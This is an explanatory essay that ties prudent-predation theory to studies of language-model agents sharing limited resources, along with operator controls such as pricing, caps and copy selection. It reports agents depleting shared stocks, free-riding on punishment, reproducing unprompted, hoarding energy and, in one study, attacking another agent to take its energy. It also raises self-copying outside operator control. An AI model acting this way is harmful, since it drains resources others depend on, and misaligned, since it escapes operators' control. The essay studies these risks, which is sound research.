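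Biologists have long debated whether predators evolve to be "prudent", catching enough prey to sustain themselves but not so much that they endanger their own survival. Critics in the 1970s objected that prudence would require selection among groups, which they considered unlikely. But Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022), in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, note that prudence has since evolved in many models that divide the habitat of predators and prey into separate patches.

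In such models, a predator type's long-run success depends on how often its populations found new ones and how long each population lasts. Suppose an aggressive population founds two new populations every ten years but survives for only ten, while a prudent one founds one every ten years and survives for thirty. The aggressive population leaves two successors and the prudent one leaves three, although the aggressive type would outcompete the prudent type if both lived in the same patch.

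Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg simulated predators that eat many kinds of prey. Aggressive predators invaded new patches easily, then wiped out their best prey. They survived for a time on poorer prey, but relying on it left them vulnerable to competitors. Aggressiveness settled at about the same moderate level even when its starting values differed by a factor of 100.

This result depends on the assumption that about 80 percent of mutations make predators less aggressive. Without it, the researchers expect the model's predators to become so aggressive that they all eventually die out. Engineers who mostly try to make AI agents cheaper to run could have an effect similar to this bias in mutations, but those who mostly try to make them more capable might have the opposite effect.

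Some invasive species have followed the predicted pattern of rapid growth and later collapse. People introduced signal crayfish into 44 Swedish lakes, where most populations grew quickly and then leveled off. About 41 percent later collapsed, after an average of 10.8 years. Argentine ants disappeared from 40 percent of 150 sites in New Zealand. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is. Overuse of prey is a likely but unproven explanation for the crayfish collapses.

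### Repeated dealings and punishment

Agents that share a supply can also get more by holding back if they expect to keep dealing with one another. Suppose each agent gets 1 unit a period as long as everyone holds back. An agent could instead grab 5 units at once, after which the others would do the same and leave nothing. If there is always a 90 percent chance of another period, holding back yields 10 units on average, which is more than the 5 from grabbing. If the chance is only 70 percent, holding back yields 3.3 units on average, so an agent gets more by grabbing.

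This threat can restrain agents that plan ahead, but if carrying it out ruins everyone equally, it gives restrained agents no advantage under selection. Selection favors restraint only if the penalty falls mainly on heavy users. If an agent takes an extra 0.2 units a period and is caught 10 percent of the time, the fine must exceed 2 units for the agent to lose on average.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many communities protect shared resources with penalties that start small and grow with repeated violations. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) explains that a mild first penalty works as a warning and lets people correct a mistake before cooperation breaks down. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) presents a model in which rewards and punishments can prevent depletion but can also make the system oscillate.

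Punishment creates another problem, because an agent that punishes uses up its own resources while everyone else benefits. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested this with language models that contributed to a common fund and could spend their own play money to reward or punish one another. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traditional models contributed at rates of 69 to 94 percent. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed at rates of 27 to 63 percent and explicitly reasoned toward letting others pay.

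Other experiments suggest that language-model agents are poor at policing themselves. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a form of punishment that increases cooperation among people did not increase it among agents, whatever the size of the model. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents that wrote their own rules were reluctant to penalize members, while an automated search for good rules produced ones that punished those who contributed too little. An outside operator may therefore have to set and enforce the penalties.

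Enforcement is harder when one member has special powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which groups of people cooperated under equal rules, but cooperation broke down when one person could take everything the others had left in the pool. An AI agent with administrator access to a shared computing cluster could have a similar advantage.

### Language-model agents that share a stock

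*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of how language-model agents manage a shared stock. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity, so each agent can safely take 10 tons from a full lake. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses. Two other versions use the same numbers for a pasture and a polluted river.

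OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for a full year in only 53 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent, and most models never did. Smaller models often destroyed the resource in the first month. Talking with each other reduced the agents' overuse by 21 percent. Agents also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

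Piatti and colleagues then added a greedy newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to establish a norm. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average harvest per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In at least one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The models in this study are now far out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

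A test with newer models also produced collapses, but only under scarcity. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model act as electricity users sharing a reserve. The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and regrew fastest when half full. After using their own power, the agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve, though they could ask for less by switching off some devices. The researchers told the agents to keep their own electricity service going and warned them that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's past requests.

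The researchers varied how fast the reserve could regrow and ran each condition ten times. The table shows how far the reserve was below its fastest-growing level, on average over 24 rounds:

| Model | Regrowth up to 13.75 kWh a round | Up to 11 kWh | Up to 10 kWh | Up to 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

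The agents preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough to meet their needs. At the slowest regrowth rate, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and more than 90 percent of the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would maintain the reserve if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before. At 90 percent, they would deplete it about as much as the language models did. The models behaved as if they were shortsighted, though they may have misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to coordinate. When the researchers had the models reason more before acting, Gemini's average shortfall fell from 46 to 10 percent, but the other two models didn't improve.

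In each run, all four agents were copies of the same model with the same instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a group can ruin its own supply without a greedier type taking over.

### Foraging, sharing and fighting

The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* lived on a grid of 900 squares. Each piece of food gave them 50 units of energy, while moving used 2 and staying put used 1. Depending on the experiment, they could also give energy away, kill another agent and take its energy, or reproduce, which used 150 units. The researchers didn't tell them to survive or reproduce.

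When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. Most reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units of energy, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. In another experiment, which capped the population at 60, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents in the same environment kept exploring.

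To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. Killing the other agent could only postpone the attacker's death by about 20 steps.

GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent when the researchers added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. If the attacks came from a stable drive to survive, such a small change should probably have had less effect. However, all reported rates are multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been only six trials per condition. A drop from five attacks in six to one in six could be due to chance.

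### When thinking uses up the budget

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five agents energy budgets and deducted energy for every token they generated. The deduction was proportional to the square root of the model's size, so a model with 9 billion parameters lost 50 percent more energy per token than one with 4 billion. Agents gained energy by correctly answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and those that answered the same question correctly split the reward. An agent with no energy shut down unless another agent donated some.

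Each run lasted 30 rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told agents to maximize their own energy, and in the cooperative version they told them to maximize the group's total. These are averages over five runs of each:

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Energy spent per round, competitive | Energy earned per unit spent, competitive | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative |
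|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 127 | 1.39 | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 104 | 1.13 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 140 | 1.42 | 30.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 330 | 0.55 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 451 | 0.38 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

The agents that used the most energy shut down first because they earned back only about half of what they spent, or less. When Hansen and colleagues charged every model the same price per token, the two larger models still used the most energy, but all five stayed active to the end. High consumption therefore led to shutdown only when it cost too much relative to what the agents earned, as in the simulated market that charged agents for tokens.

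No agent gave energy away in the competitive version. In the cooperative version, Gemma used 29 percent of its turns to donate, and nearly all donations went to the two largest models. The donations kept these heavy users running longer, but Gemma itself shut down in two of the five runs. All five models then earned less than they spent. Telling agents to help the group can protect wasteful members at the expense of efficient ones.

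Direct attacks on rivals were rare. Hansen and colleagues let agents spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone, but only one agent did so, four times in all. However, competitive agents more often advised several others to attempt the same question, which would have made them split the reward.

New questions arrived every round whatever the agents did, so these agents, unlike those in GovSim, couldn't exhaust the supply. The three small models lasted all 30 rounds of the competitive version even with half as many questions.

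### From dispositions to selection

The agents in these experiments had learned from human text, and most never evolved. Their sharing, hoarding and fighting show how particular models tend to behave under particular instructions. The experiments don't show what many generations of selection would produce, and a cooperative model could still lose customers to a greedier one.

Selection between deployed agents can arise without anyone planning it, for example if customers copy the settings of agents that use more of the supply and finish more work. Testing agents one at a time may not reveal the danger. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Hammond et al., *Multi-agent risks from advanced AI*, for the point that such tests can't always detect harmful group behavior.

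Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this kind of imitation. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games, one with a shared stock. Some strategies were for a selfish user and others for a user who cared about the group. In a simulated population of 512 users, those who did poorly tended to copy the model and attitude of those who did better. In larger groups, selfish attitudes became dominant and the overall results were poor.

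The rules of the shared-stock game help explain why group size matters. If every agent shows restraint, the group takes half the stock each round and what remains regrows to the full amount. A heavy user takes twice as much as a restrained one. In a group of four, one heavy user shrinks the next round's stock by 16 percent, which noticeably reduces its own future supply. The reduction is less than 1 percent in a group of 64, so agents there have a stronger temptation to take more, even though the stock would be destroyed in a group of either size if everyone did.

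### Prices, caps and control over copying

An operator can change which agents spread by charging for the resource, capping its use, or deciding which agents to copy. Suppose a light user earns $7 from 0.5 units of compute, a moderate user $10 from 1 unit, and a heavy user $12 from 2 units. If the heavy user gets only 1 unit, it leaves some work unfinished and earns $8. The table shows the score that determines how many copies each type gets:

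| Rule | Light user | Moderate user | Heavy user | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free compute, copies according to earnings | $7 | $10 | $12 | Heavy |
| Price of $4 a unit, copies according to profit | $5 | $6 | $4 | Moderate |
| Price of $8 a unit, copies according to profit | $3 | $2 | −$4 | Light |
| Free compute, cap of 1 unit per agent, copies according to earnings | $7 | $10 | $8 | Moderate |
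| Free compute, copies according to earnings per unit | $14 | $10 | $6 | Light |

Charging for compute favors agents that earn more from extra compute than they pay for it, but it doesn't limit total use, because profitable light users can multiply. Twenty-five of them would use 12.5 units a period, more than the regrowing stock in the first example could supply. To protect such a stock, the operator would have to raise the price as the stock shrank.

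A cap on each agent favors those that do the most with their allowance, but it also rewards splitting one agent into several. If each agent can claim 1 unit, two copies can claim 2, so the cap has to apply to the owner or the whole type. A cap on the group's total protects the stock, but if agents can claim their shares in order of arrival, it favors those that claim fastest, including those that waste what they get.

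An operator who controls which agents are copied can favor frugal ones even when compute is free, but the result depends on how the operator measures success. Copying the agents that earn the most per unit of compute could favor those that take only small, easy jobs, or those that charge their compute to another agent's account. Controlling copying also doesn't stop existing heavy users from draining the shared supply, and it fails if agents can copy themselves without the operator's permission.
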